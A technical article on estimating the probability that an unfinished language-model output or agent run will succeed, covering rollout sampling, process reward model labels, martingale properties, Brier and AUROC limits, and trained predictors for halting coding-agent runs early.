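# Predicting the outcome of an unfinished AI output, and deciding when to halt it

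## What a prediction from an unfinished output estimates

Language models produce their output piece by piece, and it usually becomes clear only at the end whether the output is good. Predicting the outcome of an unfinished output means estimating from the existing part how the whole will turn out. For example, the prediction may be about whether a half-written solution will reach the right answer, or whether an agent (a language model that works on a task by calling tools and reading what they return) will complete its task. The estimate is useful because whoever runs the model can still let it continue, stop it, start over or hand the task to a person.

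Suppose a coding agent is working on a bug in a public software project. After 20,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), it has read a dozen files and changed two, and the tests still fail. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studies whether to let such an agent continue, using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems that uses tests to check each fix. Failed runs tend to be longer, and each further step may require processing the whole accumulated history again, so finishing a hopeless run uses a lot of computation. But some runs that look hopeless recover, so stopping early can lose a successful fix. Wang and colleagues set a small monitoring model so that it should wrongly stop about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded. At that setting, it saved 14.6% to 20.4% of all tokens, depending on the model behind the agent. How much better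 a monitor could do depends on how well the early part of a run predicts its outcome.

### The value of a prefix

A *run* is one complete attempt by a model or agent at one task. The *prefix* of a run at a given moment, written h, is everything that the model or agent has produced and observed up to then. For the coding agent that includes the bug report, its own reasoning and commands, and whatever the commands printed. The *outcome* Y is the final result, here 1 if the tests pass at the end and 0 if they do not. The *policy* is the model, with its sampling settings, that produces the rest of the output. The *value* of a prefix is the expected outcome, given the prefix, if a stated policy carries on from there:

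V(h) = E[Y | h]

When outcomes are 0 or 1, this value is the probability of success. In principle, one could estimate it by copying the agent's situation at token 20,000 a thousand times, letting every copy run to its end, and calculating the fraction that succeed. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) defines the target for agents in the same way and distinguishes it from the confidence that an agent reports, which may be quite different. The value also differs from the correctness of the latest step, which *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) treats as a separate target.

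The notation V(h) does not specify which model continues the output, and this omission causes errors. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) compared the scores that process reward models (PRMs) give to the intermediate steps of a solution with how often continuations of the same prefix reached the right answer. The scores were too high, especially for weaker models and for hard, unfamiliar problems. Park and colleagues find this unsurprising because the chance of success depends on the model that continues, and a PRM gets no information about that model.

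Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, write the error as a sum. Let r(h) be the predictor's score, and suppose that the training labels came from a strong policy while a weak one finishes the job. Then

r(h) − V_weak(h) = [r(h) − V_strong(h)] + [V_strong(h) − V_weak(h)]

More training data can shrink the gap between r and V_strong, but not the gap between V_strong and V_weak. In one test, a 2-billion-parameter model continued each prefix 16 times, and the predictor's scores were on average higher than the measured success rates. The predictor overestimated success on geometry problems of a kind covered by its training data, and did so more on unfamiliar problems. The predictor's own error contributes to the overestimate on unfamiliar problems, so the geometry problems are clearer evidence for an effect of the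 policy.

The conditions under which the policy continues also matter. In *Reasoning that Travels* (2026), one model received part of another model's reasoning. The incomplete reasoning often helped the receiving model if it could go on reasoning. But when it had to answer at once, its accuracy on competition mathematics and logic puzzles stayed low until it had received most of the text. The same prefix therefore has a lower value when the model can't keep reasoning.

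The chance of success also depends on the budget. *FC-SWE* (2026) reports that, on 500 software tasks, a base model needed five attempts per task to solve half of them and ten to solve 60%, while a model trained with the paper's method needed two and four attempts to reach the same levels. A fixed token budget also affects some runs more than others. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) reports that the most expensive runs on a given coding problem use about twice as many tokens as the cheapest.

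A step limit can even leave the outcome unknown. Raghu and colleagues analysed 308 runs on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 145 of them hit the limit before producing a result. Counting those runs as failures gives the value under that limit. Raghu and colleagues instead treat their outcomes as unknown, so the target remains what would have happened without the limit. Both targets are sensible, but a predictor trained for one will be inaccurate when used for the other.

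### How the value moves during a run

Suppose that the coding agent begins with one of two equally likely first steps. Either it opens the module that contains the bug, and from there it succeeds with probability 0.9, or it opens a wrong module, and the probability is 0.3. Before the first step the value is the average, 0.6. Afterwards it is 0.9 or 0.3, a jump of 0.3 up or down, and the jumps average out to zero. The same holds for any prefix h_t and the prefix h_t+1 that comes after it:

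E[V(h_t+1) | h_t] = E[ E[Y | h_t+1] | h_t ] = E[Y | h_t] = V(h_t)

Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. Its expected next change is zero, whatever has happened so far, because anyone who could foresee a rise after the next test run should raise the estimate now. So a well-informed forecast may change a lot, but not in a predictable direction. This holds as long as the policy and the budget stay the same. Switching to a stronger model halfway through would itself change the value.

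Averages over runs that share an outcome can mislead. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) took failed attempts by the small model Qwen3-4B at problems from AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, cut each attempt at ten equally spaced points and sampled 16 continuations from every cut. In the attempts it plots, the success rate was high at the early cuts, then dropped sharply and stayed low. Selection alone would produce a downward drift, since every attempt in the sample had failed. In the two-module example, all runs start at 0.6, but those that end in failure average 0.375 after the first step, because seven in eight of them went through the wrong module. The successful runs average 0.75. The mean over all runs is still 0.6, and an observer in mid-run does not know which group the run will join.

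The martingale property also determines how much a forecast should move on average. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, measure the uncertainty of a probability p as p(1 − p), and its movement as the sum of its squared changes. For a rational forecaster, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Their example is the probability of two heads in two tosses of a fair coin, which starts at 1/4, with an uncertainty of 3/16. If the first toss is heads, the forecast goes to 1/2 and then to 0 or 1, a movement of 5/16. If the first toss is tails, it drops to 0 and stays there, a movement of 1/16. The average movement is 3/16, equal to the initial uncertainty. The expected total movement is therefore at most 0.25, the maximum of p(1 − p), for any run whose outcome eventually becomes known. A single swing from 0.2 to 0.8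 adds 0.36, which can happen in one run, but a monitor whose forecasts swing that much in run after run is not reporting the value.

Checks of this kind don't require knowing the outcomes. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) regressed the change in a language model's expressed belief on its initial belief. The slope is zero if the model updates rationally. They found positive slopes across many models and kinds of question, which means that reasoning tended to push the models further towards their initial leaning. A negative slope is harder to interpret. It would normally suggest over-reaction, but *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) points out that noise in the estimates can also produce one, because an estimate that is too high by chance is usually followed by a lower one.

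### The best attainable forecast

Even someone who knew the value exactly would often be wrong about the outcome. The *Brier score*, a common measure of forecasts, is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the 0-or-1 outcome, so lower is better. For a given prefix, Y has mean V and variance V(1 − V). The law of total variance adds the average of these variances to the variance of the means:

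Var(Y) = E[V(1 − V)] + Var(V)

If none of the run is visible, the best forecast is the overall success rate, and its Brier score is Var(Y), where Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Given the prefix, the best forecast is V, the probability of success given that prefix, and its Brier score is E[V(1 − V)]. No predictor, however large, can get a lower average score from the same prefixes. Seeing the prefix therefore lowers the best achievable score by Var(V), which is usually called resolution (*Calibrating sufficiently*, 2021).

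In the two-module example, Var(Y) is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. After the first step, the unavoidable error is the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.3 × 0.7, which is 0.15. The remaining 0.09 is Var(V), the square of the 0.3 jump, so knowing the first step perfectly removes three eighths of the variance.

Another common measure looks only at ranking. *AUROC* is the chance that a predictor ranks a random success above a random failure, with ties counting half, so that 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Take 200 runs, 100 through each module. The right module yields 90 successes and 10 failures, the wrong one 30 successes and 70 failures. That makes 120 × 80 = 9,600 pairs of a success and a failure. The true values put 6,300 pairs in the right order and 300 in the wrong order, and they tie on 3,000. The AUROC is (6,300 + 1,500) / 9,600, or about 0.81. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER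 and AUC*, give the general formula for the highest AUROC that any score can reach:

AUROC* = 1 − E[min{V(1 − V′), V′(1 − V)}] / (2θ(1 − θ))

Here V and V′ are the values of two independently drawn prefixes, and θ is the overall success rate. In the example, the formula gives 1 − 0.09/0.48 = 0.8125, the same result.

The ceiling on a predictor's score depends on how widely the values are spread. Van Dalen (2026) showed this in *Risk prediction for individual patients*, using simulated medical risk scores that were exactly right for each of 100,000 people. When the risks followed a bell curve around the middle of the range, these perfect scores had an AUROC of only 0.67 and a Brier score of 0.23, compared with 0.93 and 0.10 when most risks were close to 0 or 1. An AUROC of 0.67 partway through a run could therefore come from either a poor predictor or a perfect one.

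### Three sources of error

A real predictor does not have V. It computes a score f from some input x, which is often less than the whole prefix: the last few steps, for instance, or only the token probabilities. Let V_x = E[V | x] be the best forecast that this input allows. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, prove a chain rule for nested levels of information, which for the Brier score gives

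E[(f − Y)²] = E[V(1 − V)] + E[(V − V_x)²] + E[(f − V_x)²]

E[V(1 − V)] is the error due to randomness still to come, from the model's sampling and from whatever its tools will return. With the policy fixed, only waiting for more of the output reduces it. E[(V − V_x)²] is the error due to information the predictor does not see, and adding that information to its input reduces it. E[(f − V_x)²] is the error in the fitted predictor, which may come from too little data, poor training or labels from a different policy.

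Suppose a monitor for the coding agent receives only the token count, and the count is the same for both modules. Its best forecast is 0.6 for every run, which adds 0.09 to its Brier score. This forecast has perfect *calibration*, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, but it is useless for choosing which runs to stop. If the monitor reports 0.7 every time instead, that adds another 0.01, and its Brier score is 0.15 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.25. Suppose another monitor receives the module's name and reports 0.95 and 0.6 where the true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.3. Its AUROC is still 0.81, because AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions and the order is right, but its Brier score is about 0.20 instead of 0.15.

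With real agents, the sources of error are hard to tell apart. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, tested five models on web research and expert-level questions, and recorded the agents' stated confidence and token probabilities at every step. Halfway through a run, no signal had a mean AUROC above 0.60. At the end, stated confidence reached 0.85. Li and colleagues point to path switching as an explanation. Agents switched from one line of search to another an average of 8.5 times per run on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, and confidence in an abandoned line is a poor predictor of whether the final answer will be right. If this explanation is correct, most of the early error comes from randomness later in the run. That is plausible, but the AUROC cannot establish it, because it could be just as low if the prefixes contained good evidence that confidence and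 token probabilities don't capture. Classifiers that combined five signals did no better than stated confidence alone, which makes poor fitting a less likely explanation but doesn't rule out missing information. Sampling continuations from the same mid-run prefixes would help to decide, because they estimate V directly.

The purpose of a forecast determines which errors do harm. Search methods extend several partial solutions and keep those with the highest scores, so only the order of the scores matters, as Park and colleagues note. In training, scores serve as rewards, and the danger is overestimation. In the standard set-up that *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) analyses, a step's weight grows with exp(r/β), where r is the step's score and β controls how close the model stays to its starting point. At β = 0.1, a score that is 0.2 too high multiplies the weight by about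 seven. To save compute, *EarlyEval* (2026) halts an agent's benchmark run once a predictor trained on earlier runs is confident enough of success or failure, which makes sense only if the predicted probabilities are calibrated. When the aim is to stop harm, Y = 1 stands for a harmful ending, and the forecast has to be good before the harmful part appears, when more of the randomness is still to come.

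## Estimating value by sampling continuations

The most direct way to estimate the value of a prefix is to sample many continuations of it. One sampled continuation from the prefix to the end is a *rollout*. The procedure is short:

1. Fix a prefix h. For an agent, also save a copy of its files and the state of its tools.
2. Sample N rollouts from h independently, with the same model, sampling settings and budget.
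3. Check each final result, for example by comparing the answer with a known correct one or by running the tests.
4. Divide the number of successes K by N.

V̂(h) = K / N

Rollouts normally can't be used on a new problem, because the third step requires the correct answer, which nobody has yet. Developers therefore mostly sample rollouts on problems with known answers and use the results as labels to train a predictor that doesn't need the correct answer.

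### How accurate the success share is

Each rollout succeeds with probability V(h), independently of the others, so K has a binomial distribution. It follows that

E[V̂] = V and Var(V̂) = V(1 − V) / N

The estimate is unbiased for the policy that produced the rollouts, so its error comes only from sampling noise. When the true value V is 0.5, the standard error is 0.18 with 8 rollouts and 0.125 with 16. Halving the standard error takes four times as many rollouts.

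Hoeffding's inequality gives a guarantee for any V:

P(|V̂ − V| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2Nε²)

Estimating V to within 0.05 with 95% confidence means setting both ε and the right-hand side to 0.05, which gives N = ln(40) / 0.005, or about 740 rollouts. This bound is conservative, since the usual normal approximation gives about 385 at V = 0.5 and 140 at V = 0.1. All three numbers are far above the 8 rollouts per prefix common in practice.

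Eight rollouts can still tell a promising prefix from a poor one. In the example with the two modules, the values after the first step are 0.9 and 0.3, and the standard error of the difference between two estimates is 0.19, about a third of the true difference. A step that lowers the value from 0.6 to 0.5 is much harder to detect. The standard error of that difference is 0.25, and getting it down to 0.05 takes almost 200 rollouts from each prefix. (If a model is then fitted to the estimates, some of the noise averages out across prefixes, so each one may need fewer.)

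A fixed N also wastes rollouts when V is near 0 or 1, because the variance V(1 − V) is small there. Reaching a standard error of 0.05 takes 100 rollouts at V = 0.5 but only 8 at V = 0.02. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) criticises fixed schemes for this kind of inefficiency and proposes adaptive sampling.

*Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that no unbiased estimator of V that uses the same rollouts can have lower variance than the success share. The Fisher information of a single rollout, which measures how much one observation reveals about V, is 1 / (V(1 − V)), and N rollouts have N times as much. By the Cramér-Rao bound, the variance of an unbiased estimator is at least the reciprocal of that total, V(1 − V)/N, which is the variance of the success share.

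A biased estimator can have lower error for some values of V. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure gives the estimate (K + 1) / (N + 2). With 8 rollouts, this lowers the mean squared error from 0.031 to 0.020 at V = 0.5, but raises it from 0.011 to 0.014 at V = 0.1. Lowering the variance without introducing bias requires information from outside these N rollouts.

### Soft and hard labels

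Rollouts have been used as training labels for PRMs since work on mathematics in 2023 and 2024. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) wanted to train a PRM without paying people to mark every step. They defined a step's quality as its potential to lead to the correct answer. A 7-billion-parameter model, the "completer", generated 8 continuations from each step of about 440,000 solutions to school and competition problems. They considered two labels based on the results. The *soft label* is the share of rollouts that succeed, K/N, and the *hard label* is 1 if at least one rollout succeeds and 0 otherwise.

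The expected soft label is V. The expected hard label is

1 − (1 − V)^N

which is the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds. A prefix of value 0.1 therefore gets a positive hard label 57% of the time with 8 rollouts, and almost always with 64.

| Value of the prefix | Standard error of the soft label, N = 8 | Positive hard label, N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.05 | 8% | 15% | 73% |
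| 0.1 | 0.11 | 34% | 57% | over 99% |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 76% | 94% | over 99% |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 94% | over 99% | over 99% |

Extra rollouts make soft labels more accurate, but they push hard labels towards 1 wherever success is possible. Wang, Li and colleagues saw this when they marked 160 steps by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter completer, hard labels agreed with their marks 86% of the time at N = 4 and less often as N increased, while soft labels kept getting closer to the marks. Even so, the choice of label made no substantial difference to the PRM they trained, and they used hard labels for convenience.

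Later comparisons of soft and hard labels disagree. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, found that a PRM trained on soft labels classified 70.1% of steps correctly, against 63.3% with hard labels. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* reports little difference until the training data was limited to solutions where a language model, acting as judge, placed the error at the same step as the rollouts did. Hard labels then performed clearly better. A plausible reason is that this filter removes many of the cases in which value and correctness differ, so a hard label becomes a fairly reliable sign of correctness. None of these tests compared the PRM's scores with the actual chance of success. The soft label is the natural choice for forecasting the outcome, because its expectation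 equals the value.

### Searching for the first error

Labelling a solution of M steps in this way takes N × M rollouts. Luo and colleagues reduced the number with OmegaPRM, which looks for the first error by binary search. It takes a solution with a wrong final answer and samples 8 rollouts from the midpoint. If any of them succeeds, it treats the first half as correct and searches the second half. If all fail, it searches the first half. A solution in 16 pieces takes four rounds, or 32 rollouts, compared with 128 for labelling every piece. OmegaPRM also stores its rollouts in a tree and reuses them. With the same amount of computation, it produced 15 million labelled examples, compared with 200,000 from step-by-step labelling.

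The search assumes that at least one rollout succeeds from every prefix before the first error, and that none succeeds from any prefix after it. But from a correct prefix of value 0.1, all 8 rollouts fail 43% of the time, and the search then continues in the wrong half and cannot return to the correct one. To limit such mistakes, Luo and colleagues removed questions that were too hard or too easy for the model.

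A more basic problem is that models can correct themselves. Suppose piece 3 of a solution contains an error that the model often corrects later, but the solution fails because of a different error in piece 14. Some rollouts from the midpoint correct the first error and succeed, so the search moves to the second half, ends at piece 14, and labels piece 3 as correct. Sampling more rollouts makes this mislabeling more likely.

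Two later papers propose standards that account for corrected errors. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) counts a step after an error as correct if it fixes the error or starts a sound new approach, and as incorrect if it builds on the error. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) suggests judging only the reasoning that the model has not retracted.

It is unclear how often models really correct their errors. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that when reasoning models re-examine a candidate answer, they mostly confirm it. *FoE* (2026) also found that reflection removes very little of the accumulated error. But it classified 67.1% of the models' responses to errors within their first solution as true corrections and 32.4% as fake ones.

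Repairs are common enough to affect the labels. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared hard labels with human judgments of individual steps and found 61% to 67% agreement, depending on which of seven models generated the rollouts. They then used a 7-billion-parameter language model to find successful rollouts that had explicitly corrected the step being labeled, and counted those rollouts as failures. Agreement rose for all seven models, to between 67% and 69%.

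That still leaves nearly a third of the labels wrong. *SCAN* (2025) attributes the noise mainly to the limits of the completer, and *Math-Shepherd* had found that larger completers gave better labels. But in the data of Xie and colleagues, models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters differed little. Perhaps stronger models fail less often when continuing correct prefixes but also reach the right answer more often from faulty ones.

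When the goal is to predict the outcome, rollouts that repair an error and then succeed should count as successes. If the policy does this half the time after a certain mistake, the value after the mistake is 0.5, and counting those rollouts as failures would bias the estimate downwards. Conversely, a solution can become more likely to fail before it contains any false statement. The preprint of *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction* (Sun et al., 2025) gives an example in which a pupil wants to divide 10 by 2/3 and needs to know what number to multiply 10 by. The solution first explains, correctly, that one multiplies by the reciprocal, and the estimated value is 0.317. It then gives the product as 10 times 3/2, and the estimate drops to 0.179, although 3/2 is the answer to the question. Finally, it works out the product and answers 15, and the estimate drops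 to 0.

### Reusing rollouts from the next step

When every step of a solution gets its own rollouts, there is extra information available for free. By the martingale property, V(h_t) is the average of V(h_t+1) over the steps the policy might take next. The success share measured one step later is therefore also an unbiased estimate of V(h_t), provided that the same policy chose the step. Sun and colleagues combine the two in an estimator they call ComMCS, for compound Monte Carlo sampling:

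V̂_c = c · V̂(h_t) + (1 − c) · V̂(h_t+1)

Write V for V(h_t) and V₁ for V(h_t+1). Given h_t, the variance is

Var(V̂_c) = c² · V(1 − V)/N + (1 − c)² · ( E[V₁(1 − V₁)]/N + Var(V₁) )

There is no covariance term because the rollouts from the two prefixes are independent. Var(V₁) appears because the solution contains only one of the possible next steps, and that step may have been lucky or unlucky.

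In the two-module example, V = 0.6. With 8 rollouts each, the estimate from the current prefix has variance 0.24/8 = 0.03, and the estimate from one step later has variance 0.15/8 + 0.09, or about 0.109. The best mixture puts a weight of 0.78 on the current prefix and has variance 0.0235, which would take about 10 rollouts from the current prefix alone. Sun and colleagues report the same gain, equal to about 25% more samples, in a simulation where the next step's value follows a bell curve. With 8 rollouts for each estimate and the best weight, mixing is equivalent to eight extra rollouts if the next step leaves the value unchanged, but only one if it decides the outcome.

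The best weight depends on V and on the spread of V₁, which are unknown, so the method relies on approximations. It uses the noisy estimate V̂ in place of V. It takes the spread of V₁ from the predictions of the value model, which is still being trained. The training targets assume a bell curve whose width comes from a single observed difference, although a choice between two modules would produce two separate peaks. The method then tries a few preset weights and mixes only if the calculated variance falls.

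This procedure also makes the estimator slightly biased. After 8 failures in 8 rollouts, the calculated variance is 0, so the method does not mix and the label stays at 0. Higher estimates are mixed, which on average lowers them when they are too high. At V = 0.1, with a weight of 0.9 whenever the method mixes, the average label would be about 0.004 too low, which is negligible next to a standard error of 0.11.

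Sun and colleagues tested the labels by training value models on 180,000 solutions and using them to pick the best of several new solutions to each problem. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, a value model built on a DeepSeek model and choosing among 32 solutions reached 25.8% accuracy with ComMCS, 23.6% without it, and 23.0% with ordinary regression on the success shares. Picking a correct solution whenever there was one would have given 40.4%. With a Qwen model, accuracy was 29.0% both with and without ComMCS, and the differences at other numbers of solutions were mostly small. Searching for a weight gave the DeepSeek model the same accuracy as a fixed weight of 0.9 when choosing among 32 solutions, and slightly higher accuracy with 64 or 128. The variance formula is sound, but the practical benefit of ComMCS looks modest and depends on the model.

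### Rollouts by a substitute policy

All the formulas so far assume that the policy doing the rollouts will also finish the run. For agents, rollouts from that policy can take too long. *ProAct* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to play 2048, a game about merging numbered tiles, and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The model needed 3 to 6 seconds per move, so one rollout of 300 moves would take 15 to 30 minutes. *ProAct* instead finished the games with a policy that picks moves at random, which could complete more than 1,000 rollouts of 2048 in under 3 seconds.

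The result is an accurate estimate of a different quantity. If V_sub is the value under the substitute policy and σ² is the variance of a single outcome under that policy, then

E[(V̂_sub − V)²] = (V_sub − V)² + σ²/N

More rollouts reduce the variance of the estimate, but not the bias from using a substitute policy. Suppose the real policy succeeds from some prefix with probability 0.7 and the substitute with probability 0.5, which gives a squared bias of 0.04. The average of six rollouts by the real policy has a variance of 0.21/6 = 0.035, so it has a lower expected squared error than any number of rollouts by the substitute. A weaker substitute usually makes the estimate too low, and a stronger one too high.

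Yu and colleagues used the estimates to compare possible moves during training, and a bias that is the same for every move does not affect that comparison. In 2048, where almost any play earns some points, the approach worked if the sample was large. Training with 10 random rollouts per estimate gave worse results than training with none, while 100 gave better results and 1,000 better still. In Sokoban, 10 rollouts worked better than 100 or 1,000. Yu and colleagues explain that random play rarely solves a puzzle, so with many rollouts the averages for different moves become almost equal and the best move no longer stands out. The larger samples reduced the variance, but they brought the estimates closer to the value of random play, which in Sokoban is a poor guide to what a competent player would achieve.

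The random rollouts did not always help in 2048 either. On a variant of the game whose smallest tile is 3, a model trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, scored 6,249 without the rollouts and 5,818 with them.

A smaller version of the same language model would probably be a better substitute for the full model than random play, but its bias has to be measured. This takes only a limited number of rollouts from the full model. With 8 rollouts by each model from each of 100 prefixes, the average difference in success rate estimates the average bias on those prefixes with a standard error of at most 0.025. Large errors of opposite sign can cancel in this average, so prefixes from easy and hard tasks need separate checks.

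## Fitting a predictor to finished runs

A trained predictor can score a live run at every step, which rollouts are too slow to do. To build one, developers collect finished runs with known outcomes, cut them into prefixes and fit a model that maps each prefix to a score. Each prefix is labeled only with the outcome of its own run, so a prefix whose value is 0.7 still gets a label of 0 or 1.

### Why a single outcome is enough

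Suppose that a model gives the prefix h a score f. Its expected squared error is

E[(f − Y)² | h] = (f − V(h))² + V(h)(1 − V(h))

The last term does not depend on f, so the expected error is lowest when f equals V(h). Alfonsi, Lapeyre and Lelong (2023), in *How many inner simulations to compute conditional expectations with least-square Monte Carlo?*, prove a version of this for any number m of rollouts per prefix. Averaging m outcomes divides the noise term by m but does not change the best predictor.

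Like squared error, cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, has its lowest expected value at f = V. That expected value is −V ln f − (1 − V) ln(1 − f), and its derivative, (f − V) / (f(1 − f)), is zero only at f = V. The two losses penalise errors differently, however. For a prefix of value 0.2, the scores 0.01 and 0.39 are equally bad by squared error, but the excess cross-entropy is about five times as large for 0.01. Cross-entropy is therefore the stricter loss when a halting rule depends on scores near 0 or 1. Absolute error would not work, because its expected value is lowest at f = 0 whenever V is below one half and at f = 1 whenever V is above it.

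A long prefix almost never occurs twice, so the model has to average over prefixes that it treats as similar. Suppose the module's name is the only input for the 200 runs in the two-module example, 100 through each module. For the right module, 90 labels are 1 and 10 are 0, and the constant with the lowest squared error is their mean, 0.9. For the wrong module, that constant is 0.3. In general, if the model is flexible enough and has enough data, the fit approaches V_x, the best forecast that the input x allows.

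### Cutting runs into prefixes

*EarlyEval*, the system that halts benchmark runs early, is a typical case. Its data for SWE-bench Verified are 7,805 runs by agents built on 16 different models. From a run of T steps it makes T + 1 prefixes, the earliest containing only the task, and labels all of them with the run's final outcome. It converts every prefix into several hundred numbers and fits boosted decision trees, a model that adds up many small trees, each fitted to the errors of the trees before it. One such model predicts success and another predicts failure. (The two targets always add up to 1, so in theory one well-fitted probability would be enough.)

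A run of 100 steps yields about nine times as many prefixes as a run of 10. To keep long runs from dominating, *EarlyEval* weights each prefix by 1/(T + 1), so that every run counts equally. This has a side effect, because T lies in the future and may be related to the outcome. With weights w, the best-fitting score is no longer V(h) but

E[wY | h] / E[w | h]

Suppose that half of the runs from some prefix succeed after 20 steps in total and the other half fail after 60. The successful runs get a weight of 1/21 and the failed runs 1/61, so the fitted score is 0.74 instead of 0.5. *EarlyEval* later rescales its scores on held-out runs, but it uses the same weights there, so the bias remains. Weights that depend only on the contents of the prefix don't cause this bias. For instance, *EasyPPO* (2026) gives less weight to prompts with noisier outcomes, which in theory leaves the target unchanged.

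The choice of where to cut a run can also give the predictor information that wouldn't be available while the run was in progress. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) describes a predictor that reduces an agent's run to a path through a small number of states, such as editing or submitting. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues rebuilt it in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026). The AUROC was 0.63 when they cut each run after 25% of its length, but 0.57 when they cut after a fixed number of turns, which let the predictor see about as much of the run. A cut at 25% reveals the run's total length, which reached an AUROC of 0.61 on its own.

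A predictor trained on finished runs from many agents learns their average chance of success from similar prefixes, and that average may be wrong for a new agent. An agent's policy depends on both its model and its scaffold, the program that prompts the model and runs its tools. *EarlyEval* tested prediction for new agents on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, by removing from the training data either all runs with the tested agent's model or all runs with its scaffold. At a confidence threshold of 0.85, its predictions of success were right 82% of the time when the model's runs were removed and 69% of the time when the scaffold's runs were removed.

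### What the predictor reads

*EarlyEval* combines three kinds of input. On SWE-bench Verified, 115 numbers describe the agent's behaviour, such as how many edits, tests and searches it has made, when it last saw an error and how often it repeats itself. Another 320 summarise the words in the task, the actions and the feedback, and 82 describe the reference fix and the run's overlap with it. With all three kinds, the predictions were confident enough to stop 34.8% of runs early. That share fell to 23.4% without the behavioural numbers and to 32.1% without the reference fix, but rose slightly to 35.9% without the text. Between 94% and 95% of the predictions were correct each time. The text therefore added little to the other inputs, though it might still be useful alone.

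A language model can also read the text directly. In the same tests, a fine-tuned model with half a billion parameters stopped 18.7% of runs and was right about 90.7% of them, both worse than the trees. The form of the fitted function mattered even more than the type of input, since logistic regression on the same numbers as the trees was right only 43.8% of the time.

*Divergent Paths* (2026) keeps more of the text than word counts do. A fixed text encoder turns every action and every observation into a vector, and a small transformer combines the vectors into one representation of the prefix. The method leaves out the agent's written reasoning, which did not improve predictions beyond what the actions and observations provided.

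Hidden activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads and writes, might contain information that never appears in the text. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed coding runs through the model that had produced them, Laguna-XS.2, and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on 2,048 activations at the end of a turn. They compared it with a classifier that received only the number of tokens, its logarithm and the number of turns. On runs pooled from many tasks, the classifier with these three inputs had a higher AUROC than the best probe after one, three, five and ten turns, by 0.03 to 0.09. Much of what both classifiers detect is how hard the task is rather than how the run is going. Activations in some layers encoded length almost perfectly, so the probe had access to much the same information. It probably did worse because it had 2,048 coefficients to estimate from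 a limited number of runs.

### Two errors that pull in opposite directions

A standard theorem describes this problem for least squares. Suppose the predictor is a weighted sum of K fixed functions of the input, called basis functions, and n independent examples determine the weights. Belomestny, Schoenmakers and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal stopping via reinforced regression*, state the bound for general outcomes. For outcomes of 0 or 1 it says that, with probability at least 1 − ε,

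E[(f̂(x) − V_x)²] ≤ C · { [K(1 + ln n) + ln(1/ε)] / n + min_w E[(w(x) − V_x)²] }

Here f̂ is the fitted predictor, the expectations are over new inputs x, and C is a constant that does not depend on the problem.

The fraction bounds the *estimation error*, which comes from having a finite sample. Apart from the logarithm, it grows like K/n. If each basis function covers its own group of prefixes, every group contains about n/K examples, and the variance of an average over n/K outcomes is V(1 − V) · K/n. The term with ε grows with the required confidence and is usually small. The minimum is the *approximation error*, the distance from V_x to the closest weighted sum w of the basis functions. It would remain even with unlimited data.

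Suppose the input is a single number spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the value rises in a straight line from 0.1 to 0.9. The predictor divides the range into K equal intervals and predicts the average outcome in each. Its approximation error is 0.053/K², and the estimation error is about 0.2K/n.

| Intervals K | Approximation error | Estimation error, 400 runs | Total, 400 runs | Total, 4,000 runs |
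|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0533 | 0.0006 | 0.0540 | 0.0534 |
| 2 | 0.0133 | 0.0011 | 0.0144 | 0.0134 |
| 5 | 0.0021 | 0.0025 | 0.0046 | 0.0024 |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 0.0049 | 0.0055 | 0.0010 |
| 20 | 0.0001 | 0.0098 | 0.0100 | 0.0011 |
| 50 | under 0.0001 | 0.0246 | 0.0246 | 0.0025 |

A predictor with few intervals is too crude (high bias), and one with many fits chance outcomes in a few runs (high variance). The best number of intervals is about 6 with 400 runs and about 13 with 4,000. Ten times the data only about doubles the best number of intervals, but it cuts the total error to less than a quarter.

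The bound is useful for predicting how the error scales, but much less useful for predicting its size. At K = 5 and n = 400, the fraction containing K and n is 0.087 before multiplying by C, while the actual estimation error is 0.0025. For a probe with 2,048 coefficients and 5,000 independent runs, the fraction is 3.9, although the squared difference between two probabilities can't exceed 1. Such probes can still work because penalizing large coefficients, as Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues did, lowers the variance, though it adds some bias.

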